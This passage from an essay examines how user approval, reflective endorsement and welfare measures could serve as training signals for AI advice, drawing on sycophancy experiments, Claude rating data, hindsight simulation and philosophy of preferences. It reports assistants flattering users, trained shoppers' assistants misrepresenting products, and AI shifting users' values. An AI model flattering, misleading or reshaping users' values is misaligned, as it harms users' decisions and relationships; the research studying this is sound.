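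This figure is in percentage points. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice as often. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at only about 58%. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the user 51% of the time and the human baseline was 0%, so no ratio can be calculated. The average of 48 and 51 is about 49. The Decoder, a technology news site, also described the chart for general advice in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above people. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, used the ambiguous phrase "49% more often" in its announcement.

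The 0% baseline arises because the researchers took only posts where the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong. The 87% baseline leaves out replies that took no clear position, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions remained. The result held up when the researchers counted replies in other ways, but it doesn't mean that assistants endorse 87% of what people tell them.

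Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised them. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale.

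| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. In the chats about real conflicts, trust in the AI's competence and trust in its morality were each a little under half a point higher when the AI was supportive.

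Users also failed to notice what they were rewarding. They often described the supportive AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though it mentioned the other person less often than the critical version did and seldom suggested considering that person's point of view. As with the extroverted financial adviser, part of the problem was what the AI left out, and users are unlikely to mark down an answer for a consideration it never raised.

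Ratings weren't a good guide to influence either. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher and trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but the supportive reply changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount. An assistant's advice may therefore still influence a user who gives it a mediocre rating.

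The comparison in the live chats is less clean than it looks, because both versions of the AI had their verdicts set in advance. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

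The experiment therefore compares unconditional support with unconditional criticism, and part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of unfair criticism. Some people had probably done nothing wrong in their real conflicts, and if so, the critical version deserved the lower ratings they gave it. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

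The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence on this point, because the forum had judged the user to be wrong and people still rated the supportive reply higher. But people can dismiss criticism of an imaginary self more easily than criticism of themselves, and a forum can misjudge a conflict.

Apologising isn't always in a person's interests. For example, someone who has just left a controlling partner may be better off not repairing the relationship. An assistant that makes people surer of themselves by agreeing with whatever they say is harder to defend. It would presumably fail the test of reflective endorsement, because most users would object if they knew how it had reached its opinion.

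The preference for support was modest, at about half a point out of seven in the live chats, but its direction was the same in all three experiments, so training could still magnify it.

### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings that Claude users had chosen to give, unlike those of experiment participants, who are asked to rate answers and know they are being studied. They sampled more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from late 2024 to late 2025, and used language models to classify each one for three risks. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a suspicion that colleagues were spying on them. It could also distort their value judgements, such as by declaring a partner "toxic" when the user asked who was in the right, or their actions, such as by supplying a break-up message to send word for word.

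For each of these risks, conversations with a moderate or severe level of it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject. This matters because the risks were concentrated in personal subjects, and people who discuss relationships might rate more generously than people who write software, which could distort a comparison of all conversations together. In a separate sample of ordinary use, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, against less than 1% for software development.

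The results were different in the much smaller number of conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings fell well below average where people had acted, or judged something, against their own values. Typically, someone had sent a message the AI had drafted, seen it go badly, and returned to complain. One summary of these conversations includes the line "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings stayed above average where people had adopted false beliefs, even though some of them had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

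The evidence that approval becomes reliable once people have seen the consequences is partly circular, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret. People who wrote "you made me do stupid things" would be unlikely to then press thumbs-up. These cases also exclude users who regretted a message but never came back to say so.

The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more worrying. Consequences can correct a rating only if the user connects them to the advice. A trader who loses money on the options but blames market manipulation, perhaps with the assistant's agreement, might keep approving of the assistant.

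The main weakness of these data is that they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Someone in distress might be grateful for any patient answer, in which case the high ratings would reflect the user's situation more than the AI's flattery. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues argue only that if users noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower. That seems right, and it is enough to show that thumbs ratings don't reliably reveal the problem.

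The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The data don't support any single explanation for the rise, including training on approval. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, and people with ordinary technical complaints may have had less reason to leave ratings as the models improved.

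Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations in which the AI's next reply could easily cause one of the three distortions, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies, as in the earlier best-of-16 example.

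Choosing replies more selectively by the reward model's scores did not much change how common risky replies were. In terms of the covariance condition, the scores were roughly unrelated to this kind of harm. This is better than the thumbs data would predict, and suggests that a broader reward model can avoid the worst of users' short-term preferences. But training on these scores wouldn't remove the behaviour if the assistant already had it.

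The test can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the replies sometimes put near-identical advice into different categories because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". Such random errors tend to make a real effect look smaller.

### What approval tracks well and badly

Approval seems to work best as a signal of failures that users can see when they give the rating. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the low ratings from people whose messages had backfired. It probably holds for much everyday use, where people can see that a table has the wrong columns or that a program won't run. But the studies here focus on advice, so they provide little direct evidence about such tasks.

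User approval is a poor signal when the problem is something missing from the answer. Users preferred the extroverted financial adviser, which neglected the drawbacks of a share, and the supportive AI, which neglected the other person's side of the story. Those who got financial advice from an AI that had no information about their preferences felt just as well understood as those whose adviser had it. In all of these cases, users would have needed independent knowledge to notice the problem, and people often ask for advice because they lack that knowledge.

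False beliefs are harder still, because they can change how a person interprets the evidence that should correct them. This limits how much a developer can gain by waiting longer before asking for a rating. Waiting helps if the user will learn that the advice was bad, as when a message they were advised to send ends a friendship overnight. It helps much less if the result is ambiguous or the AI has given the user an excuse for it.

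A thumbs-down is therefore probably more informative than a thumbs-up, but only for some requests. It is a fair sign that code is bad, but when the user asked for advice, it may mean either that the answer was wrong or that it was right and unwelcome. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to replies that agreed with the forum's verdict, so a developer who treated those ratings as error reports would have trained the assistant to stop criticising people.

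Users' preference for flattery was modest in the experiments, however, and the public rejected GPT-4o's cruder version within days. Flattery subtle enough to pass for good judgement is probably more dangerous. The reply that calls the options plan "bold and well thought out" might annoy an experienced trader. A reply that discusses the share's prospects intelligently and confidently but omits how often such options expire worthless would be harder to fault, and on this evidence many users would prefer it to one that included the odds.

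## Training on what users endorse after reflection

If users approve of bad advice because they don't know what it leaves out, a natural remedy is to judge the advice by what they would think if they did know. This standard is called reflective endorsement. Users still decide what is good for them, but a developer has to justify preferring their considered opinion to their immediate one. The developer also has to find out what that considered opinion is, even though no real user is ever fully informed.

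### What an informed self would want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Someone can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. He imagined two drug addicts who both take the drug. One hates the craving and wants it to lose out to other desires, while the other has never considered the matter.

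Two traders who buy call options every payday could differ in the same way. Their brokers' records would look identical, but one of them wishes the urge to buy would go away, and a developer could learn this by asking. Frankfurt was writing about free will, though, and his account doesn't require people to know the relevant facts. A trader who is mistaken about their returns might be happy to have the urge.

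In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, and the desire is rational if it survives. The test uses only facts and logic. For example, a user drawn to call options would think about the odds whenever the temptation arose and see whether it faded.

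Peter Railton offered a more elaborate version in 1986. He compared an ordinary person, A, with A+, the same person with full knowledge of A's circumstances and psychology, unlimited imagination, and no faults in working out how to reach a goal. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want for A. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's wording, in which A+ reports "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position.

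The extra step matters because becoming better informed changes what people have reason to do. Someone who knows everything about options has no reason to take a course on them, so A would skip the course if A copied A+, but Railton's A+ can recommend that A take it.

Full information is a bad standard for judging advice about risky choices, however. If A+ knows Friday's share price, A+ will tell A to buy the options whenever they are about to pay off. That may be a fair account of what is good for A, but the assistant couldn't have known the price when it gave its advice. For training, the informed self should know the odds, the fees and the user's finances, but no more about Friday's price than anyone else does.

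### Doubts about the informed self

David Sobel, who has both attacked and defended ideal advisor theories, raised four problems with them in 1994, which *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, debates. First, people's outlooks change, so each person has many informed selves who could serve as the advisor, and they may disagree. Second, comparing two lives properly may require having led both, but leading the first would affect how the advisor experienced the second. Third, an advisor who forgot each life before starting the next would then have to recall them all together, which might be too much for any mind. Fourth, an advisor used to perfection might decide that an ordinary life isn't worth living.

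One participant in the discussion questioned whether living a life is the best way to judge it. Heroin addicts may think heroin is wonderful, but that is no reason to give it to anyone else. The same could be said of trading when years of it have made someone compulsive. However, a user deciding what to do with $20,000 only needs to compare an index fund with options contracts, which is much easier than comparing whole lives. The problem of many selves remains, since the same person may feel differently about the risk at 30 and at 65.

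Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, A+ may care about things that mean nothing to A, and then it's unclear why A should listen. If someone hates chocolate, a recommendation from an imaginary self who loves it gives them no reason to order a chocolate pie. Second, Rosati doubted that A+ is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of indifference to them, A+ would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left to choose with.

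Norlin replied by lowering the requirement, so that A+ knows only what A is capable of knowing. Rosati herself described a similar standard, a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This weaker standard is much more useful to a developer, who could at least try to find out what a calm user thinks after learning the odds.

But someone has to choose how to present the odds, and J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that this undermines Brandt's test. The same fact can affect people differently in words, in a chart or in a photograph, and no presentation is neutral. A user could accurately be told that 88% of Indian derivatives traders lost money last year, or that almost a million made a profit. An assistant that writes the material a user reflects on can influence the user's considered opinion almost as easily as the immediate one. As with immediate approval,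 a developer can vary the presentation and rely only on opinions that stay the same.

A more basic question is also why informed desires should matter if desires are what make things good for people. David Enoch compared idealizing someone's desires to cleaning a watch. Cleaning makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, correcting people's desires seems to assume that something else determines what is good for them.

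Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answered with the example of an ice cream tasting. Tasters may cleanse their palates between flavours, even though which flavour is best depends only on what they like. Cleansing helps because it gives them a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like. This seems right, and it lets a developer justify telling a user about expiry dates without claiming to know how much risk the user ought to like.

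### When reflection gives no answer

When people choose inconsistently, economists often treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) objected that this assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They saw no psychological evidence for such an agent.

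In one experiment, for example, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

They also imagined Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then gave Joe perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. This improved Joe knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but may still find neither better overall. If so, he makes no error in taking whichever is at the front, and the ordinary Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

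Daniel Hausman replied that economists can sometimes identify a person's corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. For example, someone who cares about their health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge would presumably skip them if fully rational. Another reply could define corrected preferences as those that would make a person's existing beliefs, aims and intentions consistent. That definition doesn't assume an inner agent either, but there may be several ways to make them consistent and no reason to prefer one of them.

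The objection has little force when a user has misunderstood a contract. Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes when they pay more than necessary for identical energy, and someone who thinks an option lasts a year when it expires on Friday is making a similarly clear mistake. But even once the facts are clear, users may have no settled view for a developer to find about how much of the $20,000 to risk. Infante and colleagues allow that an adviser may still need to make a client's preferences more consistent to reach a decision, as long as nobody pretends the client had those consistent preferences all along.

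Philosophers still disagree about informed preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) gives a qualified defence of theories of welfare based on them, while *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues that Railton's account will struggle to achieve all its goals. A developer can use reflection as evidence without settling this, particularly for advice that depends on facts the user didn't know.

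### Asking again later

The simplest way to get a more considered opinion is to wait before asking for a rating. A user who rates an answer about stock options the next morning has had time to calm down, but still doesn't know what the options will be worth. If the user rates it after the options expire, the rating is a hindsight rating because they have seen a consequence, though they may be furious. Delay mostly reduces the effects of mood and framing, while hindsight helps with ignorance of the result.

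Collecting ratings long after a conversation has practical problems. Many users won't answer a question about a conversation from last month, and those who do may have had 20 other conversations about the same plan. If the consequences take years, the developer will have replaced the model before the ratings arrive. Letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice to collect better data is also hard to defend. Simulating the consequences avoids these problems.

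### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, began with the difference between two values. The foresight value of an answer is how well users expect things to go after reading it. The hindsight value is how well a separate model of the world expects things to go, given what users decide to do. Leaving out their notation for time and hidden information, the two are

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

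hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the user does in that state, b(s) is the probability the user assigns to it after reading the answer, and P(s) is the probability the world model assigns to it.

Suppose the options will either double the user's $20,000 or leave nothing. After reading an encouraging answer, the user believes the chance of doubling is 70%, so the foresight value is 0.7 × 20,000 − 0.3 × 20,000, or $8,000. If the chance is 20% according to the world model, the hindsight value is −$12,000. Praise that raised the user's estimate to 90% would raise the foresight value to $16,000 but would not change the hindsight value. An answer that led the user to decide against the trade would raise the hindsight value to zero.

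Training on immediate ratings rewards an assistant for making users too optimistic. Ratings given in hindsight remove that reward, provided the world model has no access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because the assistant can't influence the model's errors. That is true, but the assistant could still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates.

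They also proved that raters who see far enough ahead will choose almost as if they had seen everything, assuming their choices follow a rule like Bradley–Terry. How far they must see depends on how quickly later events lose importance. If each week counts γ times as much as the week before, the part still unseen after n weeks can be as much as γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two answers. With γ = 0.99, this is 90% after ten weeks and falls to 10% only after about 230 weeks, or more than four years. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a rating after one month is weak evidence of the quality of pension advice.

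#### The simulated consultations

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping setting, a simulated customer could buy one of three products or nothing. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wanted the lowest price. Only the assistant could see the products' features, and some were unspecified.

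Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, made their decisions, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting to train two smaller Llama models. In the usual version of hindsight, the customer learned whether the chosen product met the requirement and then judged the service. In a fuller version, the customer learned everything before judging.

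A separate score measured true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a customer who bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77.

The table gives the shopping results for the smaller model, Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

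| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have picked the wrong assistant under both methods. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the television's description didn't give a resolution. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K.

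A weak world model seems to be enough, at least for shopping. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, reinforcement learning still produced a true utility of 0.12. Training Llama-3-8B on hindsight in the shopping setting also raised its average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43. Sycophancy changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

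#### The 200-person study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. In one of ten scenarios, each person chose a question about a feature or price from a short menu, read the assistant's pre-written replies, and decided whether to buy. After rating the service from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it. The researchers counted returns as regret.

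| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two assistants' immediate ratings was only about a third of its standard error, so people couldn't tell which assistant was better until they saw the result. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who got better results also gave higher immediate ratings. The correlation was not significant for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Training on those ratings seems to have removed much of the information they contained about results.

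This is the best evidence that hindsight can produce a better assistant, but the setting was very favourable. A television either has 8K or doesn't, and buyers found out within minutes. The researchers had told them what to look for, so nobody could discover that they had wanted the wrong thing. The purchases were imaginary, and people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their hindsight feedback would not have penalised an assistant that scared them away from a good product.

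The training data also came entirely from simulated customers. Liang and colleagues compared these with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The simulated customers always agreed with the majority about which of two shops was better, and their purchases matched people's 95% of the time. People probably agree more about which shop lied to them than about whether a risky investment was worth it.

### When luck satisfies the user

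Trading is harder because good advice can lose money and bad advice can make it. Suppose an assistant recommends a strategy that gains $100 with probability 0.95 and loses $3,000 with probability 0.05. Selling options, as opposed to buying them, can have roughly this pattern, with small, regular payments and an occasional large loss. The average result is

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $3,000 = −$55.

After one trade, 95% of users have made money and have good reason to press thumbs-up. They give these ratings in hindsight, knowing how the trade turned out for them.

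Judging a decision by its result in this way is outcome bias. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. Everyone knew the same odds, but they rated the decision more highly when the patient survived. The bias can also lead people to judge good advice harshly. If an assistant talks a user out of buying call options and the share price then jumps, the user may conclude that the assistant cost them a fortune.

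Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily help. With a million users, the share of thumbs-up after one trade would settle ever closer to 95%. It does help to change what each rating covers:

| What the developer averages | Result |
|---|---|
| A thumb after each trade | 95% positive |
| A thumb after 20 trades | 36% positive |
| Gains and losses in dollars | −$55 per trade |

The second figure is low because a single loss wipes out the gains from the other 19 trades, and only 36% of users get through 20 trades without a loss.

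A five-point rating can't replace the dollar amount, because the scale has only two points below the middle. If a $100 gain raises a rating one point above neutral, a $3,000 loss would have to lower it by 19 points just to bring the average back to neutral. Averaging removes outcome bias only if each rating reflects the size of the gain or loss and users who lost money are as likely to answer as those who gained. If users who lost money answered half as often, the average reported result would be a gain of about $21.

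Detecting an average loss of $55 also takes many outcomes. The standard deviation of one trade is about $676, so it takes around 600 independent trades for that average to fall two standard errors below zero. If a market crash hits everyone in the same week, their outcomes aren't independent, and 100,000 users provide little more information than one. A developer with many users might collect 600 trades in an afternoon, but 600 independent weeks would take more than 11 years.

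Simulation could generate thousands of outcomes immediately, but they would be useful only if the simulator uses an accurate probability for the large loss. That probability is harder to determine than whether a television has 8K. The strategy breaks even when the probability is about 3.2%. A simulator that put it at 3% would show an average gain of $7, and training would teach the assistant to recommend the strategy.

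### Mistakes that users never discover

Hindsight helps only with consequences that users see. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $770 and another $950. The assistant trained on hindsight said the $950 model was the only one with adjustable racks, so the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so the customer would have had no sign of spending $180 more than necessary.

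The fuller version of hindsight would have caught this by revealing all three products. For investments, it would mean showing users what the alternatives returned, since someone who has nearly doubled their money may still be far behind an index fund. Even that might not correct the kind of false belief that went with high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data, because some beliefs are hard to check.

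### When the assistant changes the judge

Training on reflective approval also works only if the later self can fairly judge what happened to the earlier one. A cautious saver whose values change as an assistant praises every bold trade can't do that. The saver might at first rate a life of steady savings 7 out of 10 and a life of constant bets 3, but a year later rate the betting life 9. The new rating may be sincere, informed and made after a full review of the losses, but training on it would still reward the assistant for changing the saver's values.

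In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that methods that assume people's preferences are fixed can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compared eight ways of accounting for changing preferences and found that each one either encouraged undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious.

Judging the assistant by the saver's original values keeps it from being rewarded for turning them into a gambler. The same rule would also count against an assistant that helped someone overcome an unreasonable fear of shares, even if that person was glad of the change. Requiring both the original and the later self to approve would block the gambling, but also many ordinary kinds of learning and growth.

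Carroll and colleagues also found that training an AI to consider only the near future can reduce undesirable influence, since changing someone's values usually takes time. This conflicts with hindsight feedback, which works better when raters see consequences further in the future. One compromise would be to show raters the distant consequences but reward the assistant only for individual answers, though an answer could still earn a higher reward by starting a change in values.

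Williams and colleagues' later experiments with simulated users didn't test whether anyone's values changed over months, and there is still little evidence of lasting changes in real users. Concern about such changes is strongest for assistants that remember people and talk to them every day.

### Rules that users set for themselves

A rule made in advance avoids some of these problems, because the user chooses it before facing the temptation, seeing the result or being much influenced by the assistant. *High-Stakes Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) describes an investor who has a rule never to buy more of a share while its price is collapsing, but breaks it in volatile markets.

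When an investor's purchases break a rule they set for themselves, the revealed preference standard counts the purchases as what the investor wanted. Frankfurt's account favours the rule, if the investor wants it to govern what they do. But the investor may have changed their mind for a good reason, and neither the rule nor the purchases can show whether they did. Sawant recommends recording both without trying to resolve the contradiction.

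InvestMate, a portfolio assistant that Sawant built, does this by asking investors to write down why they hold each share and what would prove them wrong. Every day, a language model compares this reasoning with the news. It adds one point if the news confirms the reasoning, subtracts one if the news weakens it, and subtracts two if the news refutes it. In an earlier version, the model could assign any score, and the scores drifted with whatever news seemed most striking. InvestMate also warns investors when they act against their own reasoning, for instance by keeping a share after their stated condition for selling it has been met.

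When an investor closes a position, InvestMate grades the decision from A to F on how they made it. A losing trade with sound reasoning gets a better grade than a profitable impulse. This is a sensible response to outcome bias. It could expose, after a single trade, the strategy that loses $55 on average, if the grade depends on whether the investor had allowed for the $3,000 loss. Luck can still affect the grade, because one of the questions is whether the investor was right about the direction of the price, and a guess can be right.

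Sawant's evidence is one anecdote about an investor who habitually bought during sharp falls. InvestMate detected the habit and displayed it next to a measure of market volatility. Sawant credits this display with restraining an impulsive purchase during a period of geopolitical tension, but didn't measure whether investors who used InvestMate did better or were glad of the warnings.

The rules users set for themselves can also be bad. Someone who swears off shares after one painful loss may be worse off for keeping the promise, and an assistant that helped write the rule may have steered the user towards it. Rewarding an assistant simply for making users obey their rules would therefore be risky. A developer could instead reward it for reminding users of the rule, asking what has changed, and leaving the decision to them.

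Users could also choose a waiting period for changes to their own rules. With a $1,000 limit on options and a two-week wait to raise it, the user with $20,000 couldn't put it all into contracts that expire on Friday. Some users would miss a profitable trade and resent the rule, so a developer would do better to judge the rule by whether users renew it after several months of good and bad results.

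## Training on measures of users' welfare

Under reflective endorsement, users make the final judgment, even if they never discover that they overpaid for a dishwasher or that their investments earned far less than an index fund. Under the welfare standard, those losses still count against the assistant. A developer who adopts this standard needs an account of what makes a life go well and a way to measure it.

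### Three theories of a good life

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the main accounts of welfare into three groups. On hedonistic theories, pleasure is good for people and suffering is bad. On desire theories, it is good for people to get what they want. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated.

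Suppose an investor loses $5,000 a year on options and loves trading. A hedonist would add up the excitement, then subtract the worry and whatever pleasure the $5,000 would otherwise have bought. But pleasure needn't mean comfort. Parfit mentions that Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Some hedonists therefore count whichever experiences a person prefers, and this investor may prefer a tense afternoon to a calm one.

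On a desire theory, a person's welfare depends heavily on which desires count. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake up every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, addiction would be good for them, and Parfit thought hardly anyone would accept that. One solution is to count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Someone who buys call options every payday satisfies a desire each time, but may not want a life in which they keep doing it.

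The theories disagree less about trading than one might expect:

| The investor | Pleasure | Desires about life as a whole | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys trading, knows the cost and can afford it | Probably good | Good | Depends on the list |
| Enjoys trading and wrongly thinks it is profitable | Good while the money lasts | Bad, if they want to make money | Bad |
| Trades compulsively without enjoying it | Bad | Usually bad | Bad |
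| Pays a $50 fee for a trade available at $5 | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Money is useful in almost any kind of life, so a developer can count a needless fee as a harm without choosing between the theories. The case of the happy but mistaken investor is harder. Parfit suggested that each theory might be only part of the truth, and that it is best for people to enjoy things that are worth enjoying. That seems plausible, but a developer can't use it to decide how much a false belief matters.

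### Turning welfare into a score

A developer could ask users how their lives are going, as economists have done with social media users. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. A typical participant wanted about $100 to do it, which implies that they valued Facebook highly, but leaving produced a small average increase in reported well-being, of 0.09 standard deviations.

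Such effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group, or about 2,000 when d = 0.09. A single answer about options would have a far smaller effect on most users' lives, so surveys can't score individual answers, though they can help compare versions of an assistant over several weeks. People can also report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little.

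Expert assessment is much quicker. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies in 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians helped write. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and each one met adds or subtracts points.

A version for finance might give 5 points for saying that the user could lose the full $20,000 by Friday, 4 for asking about debts and emergency savings, and 3 for suggesting a smaller stake. It might subtract 6 for praising the plan without evidence. The "bold and well thought out" reply would score −6 out of 12, and a reply with the warning and the question would score 9. Both replies could be scored before the share price moved.

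The weakness of relying on expert judgment is that experts disagree. In October 2025, OpenAI described work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about emotional distress and dependence. It said that training had led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standard. But when clinicians graded the same replies, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. These results also measure the quality of the replies rather than how users fared.

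A developer can also measure what happens to users' money:

| Measure | When a developer could know it | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Before the trade | Very little |
| Diversification | On seeing the user's holdings | Little |
| Expensive debt | On seeing the user's debts | Very little |
| Risk relative to means | Before the trade, given savings and bills | Moderate |
| Net return | Months to decades later | Mostly noise |

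Debt is the simplest case. If the user owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%, repaying it with part of their savings is certain to save them about $1,100 a year in interest.

We can calculate that a less diversified portfolio is riskier without waiting for a company to fail. Suppose that events at a single company typically move its share price by 35% a year, apart from movements of the whole market. If these events are independent across companies, they typically move the value of a portfolio of n equal holdings by 35%/√n. That is 20% for three companies, about the number the median American household in Barber and Odean's data held, and 6% for thirty.

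Whether a risk is too large depends on what the user can afford. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's money hurts as much as doubling it helps. Imagine a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. For someone with $20,000, staking $10,000 earns $2,000 on average, but the change in log wealth is

0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.5) = −0.034,

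which is as bad as a certain loss of about $670. Staking $4,000 is as good as a certain gain of about $400. An assistant that recommended the larger stake would raise users' average wealth and lower their welfare.

Net return is the worst of the five measures for judging individual advice because it is so noisy. The average household trailed the market fund by 1.4 percentage points a year. If a household held three shares and its annual returns had 20% of noise, it would take more than 800 years of those returns for a gap that size to reach two standard errors. Even the 6.5-point gap of the most active fifth of households would take almost 40 years. Sawant similarly argues that profit and loss looks like a good measure because it is precise, but is too noisy to be one. Averaging over many users reduces the noise, as long as they don't all hold the same few shares.

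All these measures require information about users' finances. PYMNTS's *Investors Can Now Trade Directly Inside AI Chatbots* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro subscribers personal finance tools that use Plaid, a service that links to people's bank accounts. Linked accounts would make debts and fees much easier to see, but a user might reasonably refuse to give a developer that much information just to improve its training data.

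### Judging advice by the client's interest

Finance is a working example of judging advice by something other than client satisfaction. A financial adviser can break the law by giving advice that the client loves.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, and brokers have had to follow it since June 2020. When brokers recommend a security or investment strategy to a retail customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own first. They must understand the product's risks and costs and have a reasonable basis for thinking it suits the customer, given factors such as age, savings, debts, experience and risk tolerance. They must also disclose important facts about the relationship and deal with conflicts of interest.

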